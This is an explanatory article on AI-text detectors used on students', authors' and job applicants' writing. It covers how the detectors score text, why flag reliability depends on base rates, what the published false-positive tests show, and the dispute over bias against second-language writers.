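# Privacy, consent and bias in the use of AI-text detectors on people's writing

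## What AI-text detectors do and who runs them on whose writing

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, using only the text itself. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers, publishers, employers and online platforms have begun running detectors on other people's writing. This has led to disputes about false accusations and about bias against some groups of writers. It also raises questions of privacy and consent that would remain even if detectors never made a mistake.

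In September 2025, a teacher at a public high school in Maryland sent Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old student, a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment that included a description of the music she listens to. Ostovitz replied that she had not used AI and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not answer and lowered her grade. Her mother met the teacher in mid-November and says the teacher then stopped believing Ostovitz had used AI. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reports the case, along with the school district's response that it does not pay for the software and advises staff not to rely on such tools.

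In this case, Ostovitz is the writer, the person whose text the detector checks. The deployer is whoever runs the detector and acts on the result, usually a school, publisher, employer or platform. Here it was one teacher acting against the district's advice. The vendor is the company that makes or sells the detector.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector's output is a score, and vendors differ on what the score measures. Turnitin, which has long sold plagiarism software to schools, reports the share of a text that its software classifies as machine-written. GPTZero reports how likely it is that the text is AI-generated. A score of 30% from Turnitin therefore means that 30% of the essay looks machine-written, while the same score from GPTZero means that the essay is probably human-written. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told NPR that any score under 50% means the text is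 more likely to be human-written. If Ostovitz's 30.76% was a probability, as the screenshot indicated, then according to the detector the odds were better than two to one that she had not used AI.

A detector flags a text as machine-written when its score exceeds a threshold. Vendors set thresholds, but deployers also set their own. John Grady, a teacher in Ohio, puts every student essay through GPTZero and looks further into those that score above 50%. Raising a threshold means that fewer human texts are flagged but more machine-written ones pass. Choosing one therefore requires a judgement about which error is worse, which engineering cannot settle. Turnitin told NPR that avoiding false accusations matters more to it than catching all AI writing.

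This example uses invented numbers to define the remaining terms. Suppose a school scans 1,000 essays, 100 of which were written by language models. The base rate, the share of scanned texts that are machine-written, is 10%. If the detector flags 80 of those 100, its detection rate is 80%. If it also flags 18 of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves, those 18 are false positives, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 2%. Flag reliability, the share of flagged essays that are machine-written, is 80 out of 98, or about 82%. A vendor can estimate an FPR by running its software on essays from before ChatGPT. Flag reliability also depends on the base rate, which a school generally does not know.

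### How the software reaches a score

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families according to the signal they use.

The simplest family uses token statistics. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text. The software feeds the text to a language model and looks up, at each position, how probable the model rated the word that actually comes next. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable by this measure, because a model writes by picking words that it rates as probable. The usual summary is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for the model to predict. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

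perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had two equally likely words to choose from.

In a simplified example, a model gives every word of "I look forward to hearing from you" a probability of one half, so the sentence's perplexity is 2. Changing the last word to "walruses", which the model gives a probability of one in a million, raises the perplexity to about 13. A detector that relied on perplexity would be more likely to label the original sentence machine-written, even though people were ending letters with it long before computers existed. Other detectors in this family use the rank of each word among the model's predictions, or entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible words.

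Text from a language model's training data is also unusually predictable to that model, as Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). This may explain why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book when she tested excerpts in late 2022.

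Zero-shot detectors, which are not trained on labelled examples, start from the same probabilities but compare them with a baseline. A legal notice is predictable whoever writes it, so a low perplexity means little without a baseline for that kind of text. Binoculars, a well-known method, divides the text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how unpredictable that model's guesses are to another model. DetectGPT makes many slightly reworded versions of the text and checks whether the original is clearly more probable than its variants, as machine-written text tends to be.

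Classifiers, by contrast, depend on such training. A developer collects a large body of texts labelled "human" or "machine" and has a program guess the label of each one. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce its mistakes, until it separates the two kinds of text well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and the program may come to rely on cues that no person would have thought of, including features of style that merely happened to go with one label in the training texts. Callison-Burch lists some features that can make a detector more likely to flag a text: the word "delve", frequent em dashes, and sentences that open with "notably" or "crucially". He says detectors weigh such features over a whole piece, so a single em dash does not decide the result.

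Detectors differ greatly in how often they flag human writing as machine-written. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on documents that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022, before machine writing was common. False positive rates ranged from 0.0% (Binoculars) to 100.0% (a token-statistics method called Log-rank). Part of that spread arose because the test applied the same untuned threshold of 0.5 to every detector. All 13 were publicly available tools, so the range is also poor evidence about commercial products. It does show that a report of flagged text is incomplete unless it names the detector and the threshold.

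### Plagiarism matching, watermarks and authorship attribution

Plagiarism software compares a text with a store of existing documents and shows the passages that match. Drawing on a decade of building such tools, Goldbach (2026) argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a copied paragraph has a source and a date that a hearing can examine, whereas an AI flag has no source behind it. The paper is an opinion piece, but this point is hard to dispute. Matches also need judgement, since a matched sentence may be a properly cited quotation, but the accused writer and the accuser can look at the same document. Turnitin added AI detection to its plagiarism product in 2023, so a teacher may see two percentages from one company, with only the plagiarism percentage leading to sources the teacher can read.

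With watermarking, the maker of a language model plants a signal in the text as the model produces it. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) describes how, at points where several words would do equally well, a secret key designates some of them as matches and the model favours those. Whoever holds the key can later count the matches. In Every's illustration, ordinary text matches the key at 4 of 8 such points and watermarked text at 7 of 8. If ordinary text matches half the time by chance, and each match is independent of the rest, about 3.5% of ordinary passages will have 7 or more matches out of 8. The chance of 70 or more out of 80 is below one in a hundred billion. One can therefore calculate a watermark check's error rate in principle, whereas researchers have to estimate a detector's error rate from writing samples that may not resemble the work of the person being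 checked.

Google DeepMind has watermarked text from its Gemini model since 2024. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reports that Anthropic's system for Claude builds on the same method. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, reports that it applies worldwide to new Claude models launched from 2 August 2026. Detectors still have a use for text from models that don't add watermarks. A watermark also doesn't prove that a machine composed the text, since Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, notes that the marks can appear on human writing that Claude has only edited. Southern adds that Anthropic had not yet published detection tools when it announced the scheme.

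Authorship attribution is used to identify who wrote a text by comparing it with known samples of the candidate authors' writing and looking for shared habits of vocabulary and syntax. An essay that a student bought from a human ghostwriter might fail that comparison, but an AI-text detector should not flag it. An ordinary detector has no earlier work by the writer for comparison. Ostovitz's mother made a similar point to NPR, saying that the teacher should have got to know her daughter's level of skill before using a detector.

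### Who scans whom

Most recorded scanning takes place in education. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 806 US teachers of grades 6 to 12 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. In the 2024–25 school year, 43% of them regularly used a detector and another 27% had tried one. An earlier survey by the group, reported by K-12 Dive, put regular use at 39%, but the four-point difference is within the sampling error for surveys this size. The teachers in the 2024–25 survey also gave a reason for scanning, with 71% agreeing that student use of AI had made it an extra burden to determine whether students' work was their own. They have grounds for concern, since DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, cites a College Board estimate that 84% of high-school students used AI for schoolwork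 in 2025, though that figure includes permitted uses.

Some districts buy detectors centrally. Broward County in Florida, with more than 230,000 students, is paying Turnitin over $550,000 for three years, or roughly 80 cents per student per year. Shaker Heights, outside Cleveland, pays GPTZero about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers. Broward's director of innovative learning told NPR that the software saves teachers time and helps start conversations, with the teacher as the final authority. Grady also uses detection to start conversations. After a high score, he checks the essay's revision history and then asks the student about it. He estimates that about three-quarters of the students he questions admit to using AI.

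Detectors scan tens of millions of university texts. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026) counts 33 million submissions from US higher education between October 2025 and April 2026, with 3.1 million from Australia and 2.1 million from the UK. In the US, 19.4% of submissions scored above 80%, about double the share in the other two countries. Turnitin presents this as the rate at which students hand their writing to AI, but the figure includes false positives and leaves out AI writing the detector missed. Turnitin (2026) also reported that the share of such scores rose from 3% at the detector's launch in April 2023 to about 15% since October 2025. The later figure comes from a newer version of the software, so although student behaviour has very likely changed, it is uncertain how much of the rise that change accounts for.

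Other universities have stopped using detectors, and Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects their statements. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, Yale keeps it switched off, and Washington State, where a detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, has cancelled its contract.

In publishing, the pressure to use detectors comes from the volume of submissions. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed the submission portal. Clarke told NPR that he does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, warned in May 2026 of an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts". In scholarly publishing, GPTZero's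 investigators reported in January 2026 that they had found more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Such findings are more reliable than a detector's score because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

There are reported cases of employers and clients using detectors, but few figures on how many do. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client hired someone else and told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. An outsider cannot tell which of them is right, and rejected applicants often cannot tell whether a detector affected the decision.

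Readers, journalists and platforms scan the writing of people with whom they have no contract. *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how the detector vendor Pangram, founded in 2023, has spread through this market. Its partners include Substack, which lets readers scan newsletter posts; Tremau, a content-moderation company; and PubShield, which checks manuscripts. Researchers at the University of Maryland ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and found AI text in more than 9% of them.

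Writers also scan their own work. Ostovitz now runs her homework through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites whatever they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. This demand is part of the vendors' business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'*, reports that GPTZero has more than 20 million registered users and $30 million in annual recurring revenue, and that Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed in June 2026 to buy it. One firm will then sell both the writing assistant and the detector. GPTZero has already flagged an essay by a Shaker Heights student whose teacher suggested that the cause might have been his use of Grammarly to clean up the prose.

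### Errors, permission and use

Complaints about detectors often mix three issues that need different remedies. The first is error, which includes how often a flag is wrong and whether wrong flags affect some groups more than others. Better software could in principle reduce this. The second is permission, including whether a student can refuse a scan and whether a newspaper columnist has any say when a stranger runs one. These questions would remain even if detectors were perfectly accurate. The third is what happens after the scan, when the text may stay on a vendor's servers and the writer may lose marks or work. An organization that uses a detector can handle one issue well and another badly. For example, a school might obtain consent from every family and still punish students on a score alone.

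All three arise in Ostovitz's case. By her account, the program flagged work she had written herself. A teacher ran her assignment through it although her district had no contract for it, so the district had negotiated no terms with the vendor about keeping or reusing her work. Her grade fell while her reply went unread, and the teacher later told her mother that they had never seen it.

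## What a flag proves about one writer

How much a flag proves about one writer depends on flag reliability, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Vendors tend to advertise accuracy instead, which is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly. Pangram's homepage claimed 99.98% accuracy in mid-2026, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, a guide to the product.

Suppose a school scans 1,000 essays, 50 of which came from language models (a base rate of 5%). Its detector has a detection rate of 90%, so it flags 45 of the 50. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 9.5 of the 950 essays that students wrote themselves, and 45 of the 54.5 flags (about 83%) are right. If its false positive rate is 10%, it flags 95 of the students' own essays, and only 45 of the 140 flags (about 32%) are right.

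Even with an FPR of 10%, the detector labels 900 of the 1,000 essays correctly, which makes it 90% accurate, although two out of three flags fall on students who did their own work. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on the same essays. Wheeler, a blogger who recommends Pangram, says that nobody can measure accuracy outside an artificial test, because nobody knows how many of the texts are machine-written.

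For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the general formula is

flag reliability = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are right if 1% of essays are machine-written, and 95% are right if half are.

In practice, the base rate of AI-written text can be high. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, scanned the essays in 7,462 applications to a US master's degree in public policy. GPTZero (model 3.9) flagged 29.4% of the 2025 essays with high confidence, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT was available to applicants. All the flags in those earlier cycles were false. If the false positive rate was still 0.3% or less in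 2025, at most about 1% of that year's flags were false.

A deployer that doesn't know its base rate can still make a rough estimate. Dividing the FPR by the share of texts flagged gives an approximate upper limit on the share of flags that are false. If a detector has an FPR of 1% and flags 2% of a school's essays, up to about half of those flags could be false.

New language models can also lower flag reliability while the FPR stays the same. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained their own detectors on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten, and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on rewrites by Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by the later Muse-Glimmer. If all 50 machine-written essays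 in the school example came from a model this hard to catch, the detector would flag about two of them along with 9.5 human essays, and flag reliability would fall from 83% to about 17%.

Repeated scanning raises each writer's risk of a false flag. Applicants in Isley and colleagues' data submitted at least five essays each, and in the cycles before ChatGPT, GPTZero falsely flagged at least one essay for between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a student who hands in 30 essays has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag. If errors instead cluster on certain writing styles, fewer students receive false flags, but those who do receive them repeatedly.

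Trying several detectors until one flags the text has a similar effect. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and 11.9% of the human abstracts got a flag from at least one. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%, so their errors partly overlapped. Because of this overlap, a flag from a second detector is weaker confirmation than it seems.

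### What the percentage means

A score of "90% AI" may be a share of the text, as in Turnitin's reports. Schnell points out that it may also be a percentile or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. Readers can easily mistake any of these for a 90% chance that the writer cheated. Even a real probability would depend on an assumed base rate, so a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and machine texts will overstate the probability in a class where few students use AI.

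Pangram's score measures how much AI help a text appears to have had. The model card *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) classifies scores up to 0.25 as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately assisted, and anything higher as AI. A score of 0.4 therefore means that the text appears lightly assisted, not that there is a 40% chance a machine wrote it.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer describes what can happen when people use these numbers to accuse someone. A reader accused him of using AI in an essay published about a year earlier. Pangram labelled one section of about 300 words 100% AI with high confidence, but labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, 100% human with high confidence. deBoer says he wrote all of it. Whether or not he did, the two verdicts cannot both be right. The percentage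 is supposed to show how much of a text is AI, so he also tested Pangram on a mixture of 71 words from ChatGPT and 239 of his own from 2017. Pangram labelled the mixture 100% AI, although the true share was 23%.

Readers can misinterpret an FPR in a similar way. The organizer of a romance-book community, writing as veryfineprint in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, took Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has "only a one in ten thousand chance" of being human. The rate is the chance that a human text gets flagged. If 5% of texts were machine-written and the detector caught 90% of those, about 1 flag in 475 would be false. If only 1 text in 1,000 were machine-written, with the same detection rate, about 1 flag in 10 would be false.

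### How often detectors flag human writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and a matching set written by four language models. The human passages came from novels, news articles, blogs, résumés, and Amazon and restaurant reviews. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram (May 2025 version) flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai (Turbo) flagged 0.1%, and GPTZero (API version 2) flagged 0.7%. The open-source detector, a 2020 classifier called RoBERTa, flagged 95%.

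Jabarian and Imas then set each detector's threshold for each genre at the value that best separated human from machine text. RoBERTa still flagged 31% of the human-written Amazon reviews and 78% of the news articles, while no commercial detector flagged more than 2.4% of the human texts in any genre. The comparison is unfair to open tools in general. Developers trained RoBERTa on output from GPT-2, a model several generations older than those in the test, and Binoculars, another open tool, flagged none of the human documents in Park and colleagues' test.

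Jabarian and Imas also propose a way to choose a detector, which they call a policy cap. The deployer decides the largest share of human texts it is willing to flag, adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under that cap, and then compares how much machine-written text each detector misses. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the machine-written passages, Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the language model, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero flagged 0.71% of human texts at every threshold tested between 0.1 and 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging almost nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 2.9%.

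This method is attractive because the school decides, before looking at any product, how many false accusations it will risk. It works only if the school has a good sample of human writing by people like its own students, since a threshold that keeps false flags under 0.5% on novels may not do so on homework. The sample must also be large. One flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so this test was too small to check the 0.01% cap, the strictest that Jabarian and Imas tried.

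In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words each. The passages came from 99 established authors and were divided evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all from before 2022. Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero (2026-05-11-base) flagged none. Originality.ai (Turbo 3.0.2) flagged 19, or 3.8%, and 16 of those were fiction. All three detectors missed machine-written text more often when the model was imitating a particular writer's style.

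If the passages are independent, zero flags in 495 passages is consistent with a true FPR of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The chance of seeing no flags at a true rate of p is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. But Epoch took five passages from each author, sometimes from the same work, and acknowledges that they are not fully independent. In the extreme case where a detector treats all five passages by an author alike, the test amounts to 99 observations and the limit rises to about 3%.

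Epoch's sample also leaves out most of the people whose writing deployers scan. It has no school essays or job applications, and every author had already published a substantial body of work. Professional polish could make an author's prose more distinctive or more like a machine's, so the omission could bias the result in either direction.

Other tests of Pangram help fill the gap. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, scanned reading responses from his own university course. Nakajima and Mizuno used scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages from a control period. The last column of the table below gives the highest true FPR consistent with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the texts are independent.

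| Test | Pangram version | Human writing | Flagged | FPR could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagle | Not specified | Student responses before ChatGPT | 0 of 278 | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Established authors | 0 of 495 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | May 2025 | Six genres | 0 of 1,992 | 0.15% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | Scientific abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 0.09% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | Web pages | 2 of 20,100 | 0.03% |

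Most of these tests are too small to confirm the false positive rates Pangram claims. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) puts the company's overall rate at about 1 in 10,000, ranging from zero on several kinds of writing to 0.23% on recipes. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that the company claims a rate of about 1 in 24,000 for Pangram 4, released in July 2026. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a test would need about 30,000 human texts with no flags. The web-page test comes closest to that size, and its two flags match the 1 in 10,000 rate almost exactly.

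The company's figures still call for some caution. Some of its tests use held-out texts from the datasets it trains on, which may be easier to classify than unfamiliar kinds of writing. Its results also vary by version. Emi reported 0.004% for academic essays in 2025, while Masrour and colleagues reported 0.02% for academic writing in English in 2026.

Pangram's figures are a poor guide to other products. Emi quotes false positive rates of 0.51% for Turnitin, 1% for GPTZero and 0.2% for Copyleaks, all reported by the companies themselves in or before March 2025. Less established tools can do far worse. The Authors Guild ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022, and The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* gives the scores. An obituary of Joan Didion scored 0% on Pangram and Originality.ai, 9% on Grammarly, 66% on ZeroGPT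 and 82% on Sidekicker. An accusation that cites an unnamed AI detector could rest on any of these tools.

All these tests rely on old writing, because it is the only kind researchers can be nearly sure was written without a language model. The tests therefore cannot show whether people who now read machine-written prose every day have begun to write more like it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that Pangram 3.2 flagged none of their research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent authors probably used AI, but the researchers could not tell which.

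### Writing that is partly human and partly machine

The calculations above treat every text as written by either a human or a machine, but much writing is now a mixture. Pangram cites an OpenAI study in which two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to modify text the user had supplied. One student might write an essay and have a chatbot smooth every sentence, while another might supply only the title and have the chatbot write the rest. "Machine-written" could describe both essays if it refers to the wording, but only the second if it refers to the ideas.

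Karr and colleagues tested how detectors handle this difference by having the language model Gemini 3 Flash either improve the prose of each of 642 published abstracts or write a new one from the article. GPTZero flagged 38% of the improved abstracts from the earlier period and 49% of those from the later one, while Pangram flagged 64% and 80%. Both detectors also flagged most of the generated abstracts. A flag was therefore good evidence that a model had worked on the wording, but it could not show how much of the thinking was the author's.

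Karr and colleagues count the flags on improved abstracts as a false-positive risk for people who use AI acceptably. This is debatable, because the model's instructions went beyond correcting grammar and it had rewritten the prose. A journal that bans AI rewriting would consider the same flags correct. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that the useful quantity is the probability that the writer broke the rule that applied. Strong evidence that a model drafted the text would be decisive in a closed-book exam, but would mean little where the rules allow it.

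A stricter threshold may not separate light help from heavy use. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could set a low cap on false positives so that using tools such as Grammarly would rarely trigger a flag. But in Karr and colleagues' data, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent improved abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%. The edits to those abstracts were heavier than a grammar check, so a low cap may still work for writing with only corrected commas and spelling.

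Some detectors offer a middle category between "human" and "AI", but its error rates are higher. On the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram 3.1 gave an "AI" verdict to at most 0.1% of essays in any year. Including "mixed" verdicts raised the figure to between 1.4% and 2.8%, and between 6% and 12% of applicants had at least one essay with either verdict. Anyone who punishes writers for "mixed" verdicts is relying on much weaker evidence than the false positive rate for "AI" verdicts suggests.

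Pangram reported slightly more false positives in version 3.3 on human writing that had gone through Google Translate. The model card gives a rate of 0.17% for translated academic work, but that is one document out of 600. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that AI translations are outside Pangram 4.1's stated scope. Someone who drafts in Korean and submits an AI translation in English may therefore be flagged by a detector with no published error rate for such texts.

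### A flag with no source to check

Goldbach's objection that a flag has no source behind it applies no matter how low the error rate is, and the vendor may be unable to explain the flag. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, has described his detector as essentially a black box that cannot explain a flag in detail, according to The Decoder's article on the Authors Guild test.

Schnell gives a mathematical reason why a flag can never be conclusive. Suppose human and machine texts are equally common, and a perfect detector knows exactly how probable each text is from either source. Its average error is then

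½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. It is 1 only if no text could come from both sources. A person could have written almost any ordinary paragraph that a language model produces, so some error always remains. The formula does not say how much, and on long texts it may be tiny.

The reply is that evidence can be strong without being conclusive. If a detector flags 90% of machine-written essays and 1 in 10,000 human ones, a machine-written essay is 9,000 times as likely to be flagged as a human one. Schnell accepts that a ratio of this size can be powerful evidence. It would outweigh considerable initial doubt about whether a student had used AI, even though nobody could point to a specific sentence that showed it. This reply seems right to me about the average writer, when the best current detectors are used on long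 prose of a kind that researchers have tested.

An accusation concerns one particular writer, but Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that an assessor generally does not know how a given student writes, and that any useful detector working from a single text must therefore accuse some students falsely. deBoer set out to trigger a detector, and in about fifteen minutes he wrote a 100-word paragraph against free school lunches that Pangram labelled 100% AI with high confidence. Because he did this deliberately, the exercise cannot show how often it happens by accident, but he argues that some people write that way naturally.

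Suppose a detector flags 5% of what one such person writes. A machine-written essay is then only 18 times as likely as one of theirs to be flagged. With a base rate of 5%, the chance that a machine wrote their flagged essay is about 49%, compared with 99.8% for a writer with the advertised FPR of 1 in 10,000. People like this could easily go unnoticed in a low average. If one writer in 1,000 had such a style, these writers would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall FPR, half of what a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows. Some groups of writers may contain many more of them than others.

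## Error rates for people writing in a second language

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers. The complaint alleges a group disparity, meaning a difference in false-positive rate between groups of writers, in this case the rate for second-language writers minus the rate for native speakers. A detector that flags second-language writers more often only because more of them used AI does not show a disparity in this sense.

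Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% for native speakers and 4% for second-language writers. If 5% of texts in each group are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them, as in the earlier school example, about 83% of flags on native speakers' texts will be correct, but only about 54% of those on second-language writers' texts. A teacher who gives every flag the same weight will wrongly accuse second-language writers more often.

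The groups are also hard to define. A teenager practising for an English exam and a professor with fifty papers in English may both be second-language writers. Researchers often have to guess an author's group from where the author works, and Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, object that many authors at US institutions grew up or trained in other languages. Counting these second-language writers as native tends to hide a real disparity.

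### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14). On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

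The researchers then had ChatGPT change the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell to about 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Liang and colleagues think this happened because a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable.

Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, a post for the vendor Pangram, objects that the study still counted the essays as human after ChatGPT had edited them. This is a fair criticism of the 12% figure, which is not an ordinary false-positive rate. It doesn't affect the 61% figure, which comes from the essays before any editing. If anything, the edited essays make the detectors look worse, because the detectors flagged most of the originals and passed most of the versions ChatGPT had edited.

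Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but chance cannot explain a gap this size. A detector that flags 61% of 91 essays would probably flag between 51% and 71% of all such essays. A more serious weakness is that the two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' first language. The TOEFL essays came from people preparing for an exam, who may have learned stock phrases for it, while the American essays came from younger children answering different questions. A better comparison would use native speakers of the same age answering the same TOEFL questions at the same length.

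The study is also a poor guide to current software. Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that newer detectors might behave differently. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 for low accuracy, and the education non-profits Quill.org and CommonLit withdrew theirs, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). Later citations can make the result look more recent than it is. Liang's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), includes the 2023 study as a chapter but does not test detectors again on learners' essays.

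### Turnitin's reply

The 2023 study did not include Turnitin. Annie Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, told The Markup that its detector should not have the same bias, because its training data included writing by multilingual students. The company also published its own test in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. Adamson, the Turnitin scientist who wrote it, took writing by native and second-language writers from three public collections and divided it by length. Each combination of language background and length contained up to 2,000 texts.

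For texts of 300 words or more, Emi reports false-flag rates of 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers, a difference that was not statistically significant. If each group had the full 2,000 texts, those rates represent about 28 and 26 false flags, and the true disparity could then range from about 0.6 percentage points in favour of second-language writers to 0.8 points against them. The test cannot show that the two rates are equal, but for the kind of writing it covered, it rules out a gap close to the size of the one found in 2023.

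For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap between the groups was larger, and error rates were significantly above the company's 1% target. Turnitin therefore concedes part of the charge. It responds by refusing to score anything under 300 words, a minimum it had introduced after finding too many false positives on short submissions. This protects students only if their institution uses Turnitin, since other detectors accept shorter texts. Pangram, for example, classified deBoer's 100-word paragraph about school lunches.

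Adamson adds that all of Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays were under 150 words. Length may well have contributed to the 2023 result, but Turnitin's test included only texts of at least 150 words, so it does not show how the detector would have done on shorter essays.

The reply also provides little evidence about university work. Most of the second-language texts were short persuasive or informative pieces, and Turnitin says it had no comparable collection of full-length university papers. The company ran the test itself, on a version of the detector it has since updated. Outsiders have struggled to check such results, and Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing.

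### Newer detectors on learners' English

Liang and colleagues published the essays they used, and others have since run newer detectors on them. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Emi reports that Pangram flagged none of the TOEFL essays, and that GPTZero, by its own figures, flagged one and marked another six as possible AI content.

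| Detector | TOEFL essays flagged | American essays flagged | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, early 2023 (average) | 61% | 5% | Liang and colleagues |
| Plagramme, version not specified | 23% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| GPTZero, version not specified | 1% | Not reported | GPTZero, quoted by Emi |
| Pangram, April 2025 | 0% | Not reported | Emi |

Al Ali and colleagues see this as progress, because even the best of the 2023 detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. But a gap of 23 points is still very large for a paid product. Predictable wording does not seem to explain the gap, since Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were.

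GPTZero and Pangram produced their low figures themselves, on a set of essays too small to establish a low error rate. A detector that flags none of the 91 essays could still have a true FPR of up to about 3%. The essays have also been public since 2023, so a company could have trained or tuned its detector on them, although Pangram says it keeps them out of its training data.

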